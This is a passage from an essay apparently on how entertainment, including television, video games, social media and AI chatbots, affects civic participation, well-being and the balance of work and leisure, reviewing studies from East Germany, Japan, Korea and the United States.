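| Durante and colleagues | The same, before age 10 | Membership of an association as an adult | −10.0 |
| Olken | One more channel | Took part in any group in three months | −2.4 |

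Hours watched are a poor guide to the size of these effects. American households went from no television to more than four hours a day, which lowered off-year turnout by about 2 points over ten years. In Java, an extra channel added only 14 minutes a day of television and radio, but across rural Indonesia an extra channel lowered group participation by slightly more than 2 points. This may be partly because congressional elections happen only every two years, while savings clubs meet every few weeks.

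What people watch and what they give up to watch it seem to matter at least as much as how many hours they watch. Turnout fell when television replaced newspapers and radio in America, and when cable competed with state television in Norway. It rose when Norwegians first got a state channel. The sharpest fall in civic interest was among Italians who had watched entertainment television as small children. AI's effect on voting may therefore depend both on how many hours people spend on AI entertainment and on whether they also get political information from chatbots.

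### West German television in East Germany

Entertainment might also make people more willing to accept a government they cannot influence. The best evidence comes from communist East Germany, where most people could watch West German television. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that watching it increased support for the East German government. Many scholars had believed that Western broadcasts weakened communist governments by showing people what they lacked.

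Hills and distance from the transmitters cut off most of the Dresden district from West German television. Kern and Hainmueller used a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in Dresden and seven other districts. An East German research institute conducted the survey in the winter of 1988–89 for the authorities, who kept the results secret. To encourage honest answers, the institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn.

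A simple comparison shows almost no difference in support for the government between viewers and non-viewers. But people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch, which would hide any effect in the other direction. The authors therefore used where people lived:

effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) / (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

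About 98% of respondents in the other districts watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden. If support was 0.1 points higher in the other districts, the effect of watching would be 0.1 divided by the 0.66 difference in viewing rates, or about 0.15 points. This estimate applies to people who would watch if reception was easy but not otherwise.

After controls for age, sex and parents' occupations, watching West German television raised East Germans' agreement with three statements of support for the regime by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. The statements covered belief in Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and approval of how the state used its power. Kern and Hainmueller describe the increase as 11% to 15%. Judging by the spread of answers, it is about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, slightly more than the effect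 on civic interest among Italians who had early access to Mediaset as children.

West German reports of crime and unemployment may have made life in the East look better. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could be due to chance. Watching more clearly raised satisfaction with the options for free time, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that East Germans used West German television mainly to escape from a dull life with few cinemas, restaurants or clubs, and that this made the government easier to tolerate. Since the channels also carried critical news about East Germany, the estimate is the net effect of news and entertainment, and entertainment alone may have had a larger effect.

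Dresden was similar to the other districts in housing, jobs, health care and pollution, and had voted much like them in 1946, before television. This makes it less likely that Dresden was unhappier for some other reason. The result also held in a 1984 survey, and when Dresden was replaced with Greifswald, a northern town that mostly had no reception either.

Applications to emigrate fit the same pattern. People who applied risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted. Within the Dresden district, counties without West German television averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. There were only 16 counties, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

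The authorities eventually reached a similar view. In the 1960s, party youth squads tore down antennas that pointed west. By the 1980s, people in areas with poor reception were putting up illegal satellite dishes. When officials ordered the town of Weissenberg to remove one, its mayor and local party leaders objected that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. They wanted to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The national leadership lifted most restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

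This is evidence that entertainment can make people more content with a government they cannot vote out. It doesn't show that entertainment reduced their influence, because East Germans had very little to begin with. Applying to leave was one of the few ways to put pressure on the state, and television seems to have made people less likely to apply. But the extra contentment did not keep the government in power. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, nine months after the survey ended, even though most East Germans could watch West German television every night.

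## Are people better off?

By revealed preference, the usual standard in economics, the people of Weissenberg were better off with their illegal satellite dish because they had chosen to put it up. If this standard holds, better entertainment can't hurt the person who chooses it, even if they earn less as a result. There are good reasons to doubt that it always holds, but it gives a first idea of how large the gain might be.

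### The value of a better pastime

Between 2004 and 2014, Americans aged 21 to 55 spent an average of 127 hours a year on games and other recreational computing, according to Aguiar and colleagues. The typical worker in this age group earned $17.90 an hour, or about $13.40 after tax at an assumed rate of 25%. From the falling prices of games and computers, the authors estimate that the pastime improved by 3.6% a year. In their model, a 3.6% improvement is worth as much to a person as 3.6% more time for the pastime. If an hour is worth the after-tax wage, the value of one year's improvement is

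127 hours × 3.6% × $13.40 ≈ $61 per person per year

Each year's improvement adds about the same amount, so after ten years the gain would be more than $600 a year. A man in his twenties who spends 6.1 hours a week on computing would gain about $153 from one year's improvement, if his time is worth the same.

The 3.6% figure depends on what people were willing to pay. Games and computers of a given quality became 13.3% cheaper each year relative to other goods, so this year's model cost roughly that much more than last year's. Households spent $464 a year on the equipment, and 13.3% of that is about $62. The calculation therefore assumes revealed preference, meaning that people who paid extra for the newer model got their money's worth, and it can't test that assumption.

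Lost pay does not cancel this gain, because the extra free time is worth slightly more to a young man than the pay he gives up. Better computing is estimated to have lowered young men's working hours by 2.2%, which is about 43 hours a year, or $580 in take-home pay at the same wage. The first extra hour of free time is worth 2.5% more to him than the pay it replaces, and the difference shrinks to zero by the last. On average, the 43 hours are worth about 1.25% more to him than the pay, which leaves him about $7 a year better off.

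Nearly all of his gain comes from better games in the hours he would have played anyway, and almost none from working less. If he overrates an hour of play by just 2%, the $7 is wiped out and he would have done better to keep his shifts. He would still be glad of the better games.

Products without a price are harder to value. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2020) give an example of the usual method in *Digital Addiction*, the published plan for an experiment. If American adults spend three hours a day on their smartphones and each hour is worth $5 to them, smartphones provide $1.4 trillion a year in benefits. They warn that such figures are too high if people use their phones more than is good for them. Their experiment was designed to measure any such overuse.

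### Using more than one intends

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarize the results of a study they first published in 2022. In 2020 they recruited 1,933 American adults through Facebook advertisements. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a group the researchers call social media.

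The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance how much they wanted to use an app. They weren't paid to set limits, but 89% did, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that at least some of them used their phones more than they intended.

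To estimate the total effect, Allcott and colleagues used a model in which an app is more attractive in the moment than it seems in advance. They estimated the strength of this temptation from how much the limits reduced use and how much people would pay for the limits and the bonus. They concluded that without self-control problems, people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day. Habit accounts for part of the excess, because overuse on one day leads to more use later.

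The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones.

People overuse social media by many hours, but the estimated harm in dollars is small. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Overuse of 48 minutes a day adds up to about 17 hours in that time, so each excess hour leaves a person only about 27 cents worse off. Most of those hours are still worth something to the people who spend them. Across all American users, the loss is $20.3 billion a year, while estimates of the benefits from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can therefore use social media too much and still gain from it overall.

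These estimates come from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, before short videos became so popular. The participants had answered an advertisement, and when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and people who had to find such a tool themselves in a settings menu would probably use it less.

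It is unclear how far the result applies to games and television. In the same survey, both ranked below social media among activities people felt they did too much or too little. But even a much weaker temptation than the one measured here could turn the young man's $7 gain from working less into a loss.

Habit could also make a temporary withdrawal from work last longer. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that someone who loses a job in a recession may play more, then become better at games or more attached to them, and so be less willing to work when jobs return. Their estimates leave out this effect because the time diaries can't show whether gaming is habit-forming.

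The hours people spend on AI entertainment will not be enough to show whether they benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues distinguish between features that make people want to spend more time on an app in future and features that make them want to limit their use. People might keep watching an AI-generated series because it is very good, or because each episode ends where it is hardest to stop watching. Both would increase viewing, but only the first would reliably make people better off. Offering viewers a time limit that starts the next day, as Allcott and colleagues did in their experiment, would help to distinguish the two.

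### Products people wish did not exist

Someone with perfect self-control may still use a product they would rather nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. A student who dislikes Instagram may join because everyone else is on it and staying away would mean missing invitations and gossip. Their joining then makes it harder for others to stay away.

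The researchers asked more than 1,000 students how much money they would accept or pay to have their accounts switched off for four weeks. They told the students that some of the choices might be carried out for real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the average amounts:

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
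|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Student needs $55 | Student needs $47 |
| The student leaves and others are asked to leave too | Student needs $39 | Student needs $37 |
| All participating students on campus leave (users' answers) | Student would pay $24 | Student would pay $6 |
| All participating students on campus leave (with non-users' answers) | Student would pay $43 | Student would pay $9 |

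By the measure in the first row, TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user, but the same users would pay an average of $24 to be rid of it if everyone else left too. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would pay something to have everyone leave it. Users who wished the platforms did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, a reason chosen by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, a non-social app that the researchers included for comparison.

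The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on it, so the average depends on how strongly that minority felt. In the choices about money, 60% of TikTok users would rather everyone left, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it when asked directly. Some students may have wanted a month's break rather than a permanent end to the platform.

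Parents face a similar problem when their children's classmates get smartphones. In an American scheme called Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed. More than 145,000 families have joined, according to Allcott and colleagues.

AI entertainment may be less prone to such traps when people use it alone. If a show is made for only one viewer, nobody else misses out by not seeing it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that AI-generated content could weaken the pull that comes from other people's use of a platform. But AI entertainment could also create a different trap. If most of a person's friends stay home with entertainment made for them, that person has fewer people to meet, and staying home becomes their best choice too. The experiments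 with TikTok and Instagram did not test this, but researchers could use the same method to do so by asking people what they would pay for their friends to use such products less.

### Costs to other people

A choice that benefits the person who makes it can still harm others, and lost tax is the easiest harm to measure. At a tax rate of 25%, the state loses about $4.50 for every hour that someone on the typical wage stops working. If better games lead a young man to work 43 hours less a year, the state loses about $190. He gains only about $7 from working less, so his decision leaves him and other taxpayers worse off overall. The better games may still benefit them overall, because a few years of improvements would be worth more to him than the lost tax.

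Some harms fall on people nearby. In China, for example, heavy phone use lowered the grades of users' roommates. Other harms are spread across a whole society, such as the inventions that are never made in Rachel's growth model.

Loss of civic life is another harm that people may not consider when they choose how to spend an evening. A villager in Java who skips a savings club meeting to watch television misses only that meeting, but if enough members do the same, the club closes, even for those who never owned a television. The dollar figures for self-control problems don't include such effects.

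### Television, games and well-being

Experiments and natural experiments that measure people's well-being offer a check that does not assume people choose wisely.

Allcott and colleagues cite two trials in which people deactivated their social media accounts. Four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a later trial, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05. In Allcott and colleagues' own experiment, the payments to cut social media use raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, while the effect of the time limits was 0.04 and could be due to chance.

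A gain of 0.09 standard deviations is small, but it is roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and group training. In the 2020 experiment, the gain came mainly from better concentration. Neither intervention clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

In Japan, more gaming seems to have made people feel better. Nintendo's Switch and Sony's PlayStation 5 were scarce during the pandemic, so shops held lotteries for the right to buy one. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 97,602 people aged 10 to 69, including 8,192 who had entered a lottery. Winners played about half an hour a day more than losers. Winning a Switch lottery lowered psychological distress by 0.18 standard deviations, and winning a PlayStation lottery lowered it by 0.08 and raised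 life satisfaction by 0.15.

Some lottery losers found a console elsewhere, so Egami and colleagues also estimated the effect of owning one. A Switch lowered distress by 0.60 standard deviations and a PlayStation by 0.12. An extra hour of play a day lowered distress by 0.20 and raised life satisfaction by 0.27, though the benefit was smaller for people who already played more than three hours a day.

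The Switch result looks too large to come from half an hour of extra play alone. Winning something scarce is a pleasure in itself, and a new console may matter more when people can't go out. The lottery entrants were also unusually keen on games, with about 35% describing themselves as hardcore gamers, compared with 14% of people who had not entered. An outside researcher noted in comments published by the Science Media Centre that the study does not address long-term effects. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* reaches a more neutral conclusion.

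The evidence on television covers a longer period. Until the 1980s, West Germany allowed only a few public channels. When commercial television began, most homes did not yet have cable or satellite, so broadcasters had to use whatever frequencies were free on public transmitters. In *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), Chadi and Hoffmann compared people living near the most powerful of these transmitters, at Wesel, with people elsewhere. They used 20,278 observations from 1987 to 1989, taken from a yearly survey of the same adults.

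People who could receive the new channel watched about 1.6 hours more television a week, on top of an average of about 20 hours. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their health did not get worse. Their hours of paid work did not change, and they seem to have taken the time from housework. The rise in life satisfaction disappeared for a time in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, but was back in 1992.

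This effect is also surprisingly large. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction by roughly 0.5 to 1 point on the same scale, so an hour and a half of commercial television a week would make up for about a third or more of that loss. Nearly all the people who gained access lived in one region, so anything else that improved life there in 1989 could have contributed. Chadi and Hoffmann found no earlier difference in trends between the regions, and their result held after controlling for local employment and population. Television also had more room to improve then, because these families had only a few public channels, while a family today already has more shows than it could ever watch.

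| Change | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|
| Four weeks without Facebook | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Five further weeks without Facebook or Instagram | About +0.05 standard deviations |
| Payment to use social media 56 minutes a day less, for three weeks | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Win in a PlayStation 5 lottery | +0.15 standard deviations of life satisfaction |
| Win in a Switch lottery | −0.18 standard deviations of distress |
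| Commercial television in West Germany | +0.29 points of life satisfaction (scale of 0 to 10) |

Simple comparisons would have been misleading in both Germany and Japan. West Germans who watched more television were less satisfied with their lives, but Chadi and Hoffmann attribute this to less satisfied people watching more. In Japan, some of the simple comparisons linked gaming with more distress, although winning a console reduced distress. Surveys showing that heavy users of a new technology are unhappy are therefore weak evidence that the technology made them unhappy.

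Social media may differ from television and games because people compare themselves with others on it and feel pressure to keep up. People also check it throughout the day, which could explain why they concentrate better when they cut back. Some AI entertainment, such as a personalized drama, is more like television, while an AI companion that sends messages during working hours is more like social media.

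### Chatbots and loneliness

Experiments suggest that chatbots can comfort people and still leave them with less human company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on AI companions, describes experiments in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, a companion designed to support well-being improved students' moods compared with those of students who did not get the app. But in another study, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen fellow participant. That comparison somewhat favored the human partners, because the pairs had first met briefly in person.

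Longer trials have tested whether people see less of each other. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

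These variations made little difference. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 was 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with voice than with text, and 0.03 points higher with personal conversations than with open-ended ones. Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

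At the end of the study, people who had talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more, even after the researchers accounted for their answers at the start. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so people who were having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, far less than the hours some people spend with AI companions.

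In a more recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users $40 a week to give up AI. They randomly assigned some to stop for two weeks and a comparison group to stop for a single day. The two-week break made people less lonely and led them to interact more with others, even though most participants used AI for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

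One possible explanation is that people who can't ask a chatbot ask a colleague or friend instead. The result may not apply to the most attached users, who would be less likely to give up AI for $40 a week. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people would keep up the extra contact.

Companions might also become harder to give up over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. After a single conversation, this made no difference to whether people said goodbye to the chatbot, which the study treats as a sign of attachment. After a month of repeated conversations it did, and people also felt more distress at parting from the chatbot. The study raises the possibility that using such chatbots makes people want to use them more. Attachment isn't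 harmful in itself, but it makes repeated use weaker evidence that someone is benefiting.

Observational studies, including *Living with AI Companions* (2026), also link AI companions to lower well-being. That paper attributes the link to less contact with people. Such comparisons were misleading for television and games, so the trial in which people stopped using AI is better evidence. It suggests that a chatbot's effect on loneliness depends on what it replaces. An evening with a companion may be better than one alone with YouTube but worse than one with a friend.

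### Happier with less influence

Welfare is how well a person's life goes, and agency here means how much influence that person has over the institutions that govern them. The two can move in opposite directions. Commercial television made West German adults more satisfied with their lives. Similar light entertainment on Italian television made people who had watched it as small children less interested in politics. The studies cover different countries and age groups, but their findings are compatible, since someone can enjoy the programs and also pay less attention to who runs the country.

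People can also participate less without losing anything they would notice. For example, corruption did not rise in Java when attendance at meetings about roads fell. Many people are also unhappy with governments they have some influence over, so higher well-being is not evidence of either more or less influence.

Someone who believes that people's choices show what is good for them can make a strong case from the evidence on welfare. Earlier fears about television and games relied heavily on comparisons that confused cause and effect. In studies with better comparisons, more television and more gaming made people feel better, and even the overuse of social media cost the average user only about $80 a year. Many jobs are dull, and people who do less of them because they can afford to are not making an obvious mistake. Most people also have very little influence to give up, since one vote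 almost never decides an election. If they would rather watch a good series than attend a council meeting, it is hard to see why anyone else should overrule them.

Opponents accept much of this but object to adding up individual choices. One person who stops following politics gives up almost nothing, but if millions do so, they all lose a way to hold their government to account. The TikTok trap worked the same way, since each student did best by staying although many would have preferred that everyone left. A citizen might enjoy staying home and still prefer a society in which most people, including that citizen, took part. Choices about how to spend an evening can't reveal this preference, because nobody can choose for everyone at once.

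Surveys of well-being measure how people feel while governments and employers still need them, but people may need influence most later, if those institutions begin to treat them badly. A happy population could then discover that it no longer has the means to object. Defenders of free choice can reply that dissatisfied people will start voting and organizing again, as East Germans did in 1989 despite years of West German television. That reply is persuasive as long as people can still regain their influence, but it is much weaker if the economy and the state have stopped depending on them.

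## What AI has done to free time and work so far

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so researchers now have a few years of data on how people spend their time when they can use AI. The data need careful reading because AI can affect the split between work and leisure in three ways, and not all of them change working hours in the same direction.

| What AI changes | Effect on the balance | Likely effect on working hours |
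|---|---|---|
| Chores take less time | People have more free time, so another free hour is worth less to them | Slightly longer |
| Pastimes get better | Another free hour is worth more, if people don't tire of the pastime quickly | Shorter |
| An hour of work produces more | Pay may rise, which makes free time more expensive | Longer, unless the income effect is larger |

Faster chores can increase leisure, as better pastimes do, but they also make people more willing to work. Someone who finishes the week's errands early has less reason to turn down a shift, much as British mothers took part-time jobs when television kept their children busy. Aguiar and colleagues' estimates for young American men suggest roughly how large this effect is. These men had about 63 hours of leisure a week, so one more hour is a rise of 1.6%. That would lower the value of another free hour by about 1.3%, and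 the men would then work about 25 minutes more a week. A rise in leisure among AI users is therefore evidence that AI draws people away from work only if better pastimes caused it.

### Faster chores at home

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The households let Comscore, a company that measures website audiences, track what they did online in exchange for free software and similar rewards. The researchers used a language model to sort 160,000 websites by purpose. They counted sites for studying, shopping, job hunting and health information as productive, so "productive" here mostly means unpaid chores. They counted social media, streaming and games as leisure, and put sites with both uses, such as YouTube, in a mixed category.

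By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT on these computers, up from 9.3% a year earlier. ChatGPT took up only 0.4% of all browsing time.

A simple comparison of users and non-users could mislead. Someone who has just lost a job may ask ChatGPT for help with cover letters and also have more time for Netflix. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted ChatGPT use from what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They calculated how much of its browsing time went to sites such as Wikipedia, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. Among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area, those with more of this exposure were more likely to take up ChatGPT later. The researchers then checked whether the browsing of these households also changed more between 2022 and 2024:

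effect of ChatGPT on leisure browsing = (effect of exposure on leisure browsing) / (effect of exposure on ChatGPT use) = 0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5

The result of 1.5 is in logarithms, so it means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, did not change. Leisure's share of browsing rose by 31 percentage points.

The estimates of time are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from about 1.1 to 18 times the previous time. For productive browsing, it runs from about a third of the previous time to nearly three times, so the study doesn't establish whether time on chores stayed the same. The rise in leisure's share is estimated more precisely, with an interval of about 16 to 45 percentage points.

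Gregor Schubert, one of the three researchers, gives two possible explanations in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* (Augmented Returns). ChatGPT might have made leisure browsing more enjoyable, or it might have sped up chores and left more time for leisure. The browsing records support the second explanation. In the half-hours when households used ChatGPT, they spent about 80% of their browsing time on productive sites and 8% on leisure sites. The productive share was 25 percentage points higher than at the same time of day among similar households that never used ChatGPT.

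So the extra leisure in this study seems to come from freed time rather than better entertainment. But the method would miss people who chat with ChatGPT for fun without visiting other sites. Blank and colleagues cite a February 2024 Pew survey in which 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT and 17% had used it for entertainment, so about three-quarters of users had tried it for fun.

It is also unclear where the time for the extra leisure browsing came from. If people spent as long on online chores as before, it did not come from those chores. ChatGPT may have saved them time elsewhere, for example on phone calls or trips to a shop. Or they may have watched on a laptop what they used to watch on a phone or television, leaving their total leisure unchanged. The data cover neither phones nor life offline, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

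### How much faster were the chores?

Blank and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT made households 76% to 176% more efficient at productive tasks online. They adapt the method that Aguiar and colleagues used for video games:

1. When total browsing time rises by 1%, leisure browsing rises by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%. The ratio of the two is 0.68.
2. Leisure browsing rose by 1.51 in logarithms. Without faster chores, productive browsing should have risen by 0.68 × 1.51, or about 1.02.
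3. It rose by only 0.01. The gap of 1.01 is equivalent to a factor of about 2.76, or a gain of 176%.

If ChatGPT also made leisure browsing somewhat better, faster chores explain less of the gap, and the estimated gain falls to 76% in the researchers' preferred range. Other combinations of assumptions in the same table lower it to about 1%.

These percentages do not measure how much faster people did their chores. In the model, people who can do a chore faster also do more of it, so only part of the speed-up appears as saved time:

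gap = (1 − η) × ln(speed-up)

Here η describes how slowly the value of doing more chores falls. The paper calls its result a scaled gain for this reason, but compares it with ordinary speed-ups measured at work, which range from about 25% to 56%. With the paper's middle value of η, about 0.84, a scaled gain of 176% means that people did their online chores more than 500 times as fast, and a scaled gain of 76% means about 30 times as fast. Every combination in the table implies a speed-up of at least 20 times.

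Such a large speedup is hard to believe as an average for all the studying, shopping and form-filling that people do online, though some tasks may go that fast. Blank and colleagues give the example of someone who finds out how to fix a leaking faucet in under two minutes instead of 20 to 30. The weak point in the calculation is probably the estimate that leisure browsing rose to 4.5 times its former level, since the rest depends on it.

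Households with high exposure may also have changed their browsing for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. For example, a household that used study sites heavily in 2021 may have included a student who later graduated and had more free evenings. Such explanations are less likely because these households showed no unusual trend in the year before ChatGPT came out. The study is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT shifted home browsing towards leisure, but weak evidence of the size of that shift.

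By the end of 2024, 20% of high-income households had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 13% of low-income ones. By contrast, cheaper recreation in earlier decades mainly benefited Americans with little education and low pay. If AI saves time mostly for people with good jobs, it frees hours for those who lose the most pay by working less. Michael Blank notes in SIEPR's *AI's big productivity boost* that people do not seem to use the freed time to learn new skills, so there is little sign that it will raise their future pay.

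### Easier days at work in Korea

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for their jobs, and 37% had done so in the previous week. For each of their main tasks, users reported how AI had changed the time required and the amount they produced.

Recent users of AI saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. About half of these users saved nothing, while a small group saved more than 20%. Data analysis and problem-solving sped up the most, by about 12%.

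Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the saved time mainly as leisure on the job, meaning breaks and idle time. This leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work. Time saved and reported increases in output were almost uncorrelated (0.008), though workers who saved the most time should have reported the largest increases if they had used it to do more work.

These two figures do not match well. In a 40-hour week, 3.8% is about an hour and a half and 1.3 points is about half an hour, so leisure on the job would account for roughly a third of the time saved. It is unclear where the other hour went. The workers also had to estimate all of this from memory, and few people know how much they would have produced without AI.

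The results on job satisfaction support Suh and Oh's interpretation. Saving 10% of working time was associated with a 0.39-point rise in satisfaction on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 0.07 points for producing 10% more. Many salaried workers have a fixed amount to produce and earn nothing extra for doing more, so those who work faster may as well rest.

This is a small shift toward leisure, but statistics on working hours would not show it because the workers are still in the office and on the payroll. It may not last, because an employer who notices the slack can raise targets or employ fewer people. The gain in leisure could then turn into displacement.

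### Longer workdays in exposed American jobs

American evidence, by contrast, links AI to longer working hours and less leisure. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the same time diaries as Aguiar and colleagues to compare 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, with 2022. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could help with. Relative to workers at the 25th percentile of this ranking, those at the 75th gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure. The study left out the technology sector, so the result does not come from people who build AI.

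Jiang and colleagues offer three reasons:

- **Higher productivity.** If AI makes an hour of work more valuable, both workers and employers have a reason to add hours. From 2004 to 2023, hourly pay was higher in occupations whose tasks AI complemented.
- **Closer monitoring.** When offices closed in 2020, hours rose more in jobs that people could do from home and that were more exposed to AI monitoring technology.
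- **Weak bargaining power.** Workdays lengthened most where a few employers dominate the local job market, or where firms compete so hard that customers get the benefit of higher productivity.

An increase of 3.75 hours is more than 10% of the average working week, which is a lot for a tool that many workers had not yet tried. Using the Frisch elasticity of 0.86 from Aguiar and colleagues, higher pay alone could explain the increase only if wages had risen about 12% more in highly exposed jobs than in less exposed ones within a year. Monitoring and weak bargaining power may explain part of the increase. But many of the occupations exposed to ChatGPT are office jobs, whose hours may have changed in 2023 as remote work and hiring settled down after the pandemic.

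The effects measured over a longer period are smaller and more believable. From 2004 to 2023, the same difference in exposure to AI technology of all kinds was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 more hours when Jiang and colleagues looked only at changes within each occupation.

People in jobs exposed to AI lost time for socializing, relaxing and travel, but hardly any screen time. Television and computing are leisure luxuries, which means they should shrink the most when free time shrinks. One possible explanation for why they didn't is that screens were improving relative to other pastimes. Another is that people who get home late are too tired to do anything but watch television.

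### How both results can hold

Suh and Oh asked how long tasks took, while Jiang and colleagues measured how long people worked. An analyst who drafts a report in half the time might take a longer coffee break but still leave the office at seven, because the manager now wants two reports. A time diary would probably count a short break as work, so the longer American workday could include some of the same kind of leisure that Korean workers described.

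The two results could also differ because they reflect different kinds of jobs. A worker whose pay and output are fixed can keep the time that AI saves, while one whose employer can see how fast the work goes and ask for more may end up with a longer day. Neither study observed both kinds of job in the same country and year, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Neither study shows people working less because their free time has improved. The Korean workers rested because their tasks took less time, and the Americans worked more.

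### How much AI entertainment people use

Official time diaries do not yet show a jump in leisure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that Americans aged 15 and over had 5.2 hours of leisure a day in 2025 and spent half of it watching television. Compared with the bureau's *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025), daily leisure rose from 3.8 to 3.9 hours for people aged 35 to 44 and fell from 7.6 to 7.4 hours for those over 75.

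Time spent on games and leisure computing, which includes social media, rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT. iHeart's *New Survey Reveals How We Spend Our Time* (2023), which summarizes the 2022 survey, reports 34 minutes for that year. Daily use therefore grew by about 1.3 minutes a year before ChatGPT and by about one minute a year afterwards. Daily television viewing fell by about ten minutes between 2022 and 2025.

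Teenagers may be an exception. Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 1.5 hours a day on games and leisure computing in 2025, up from 1.3 hours in 2024, according to NewsNation's *Americans spending less time reading, survey finds*. But the 2025 survey reached only about 6,100 people of all ages and missed six weeks because of a government shutdown, so the increase could be due to chance.

The diaries measure AI entertainment poorly. The published category combines board games, video games, social media and other computer use. Interviewers record only a person's main activity, so they miss messaging an AI companion during a film or listening to AI-generated music while cooking.

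Supply and demand are both clearest in music, because the French streaming service Deezer detects and labels AI-generated tracks. In early 2025 it received about 10,000 such tracks a day. By April 2026 it received nearly 75,000 a day, or 44% of all uploads, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). A few months later, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

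AI tracks make up 44% of new songs on Deezer but only 1% to 3% of streams, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Even this may overstate demand, because Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. At that rate, real listening to AI music would be less than half a percent of all streams.

The gap between uploads and streams is less striking given that most listening is to older songs, so any new track is unlikely to find an audience. Deezer also reduces demand for AI tracks by keeping them out of its recommendations. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it has excluded more than 42 million so far. On Spotify, by contrast, some AI-generated bands have attracted millions of streams.

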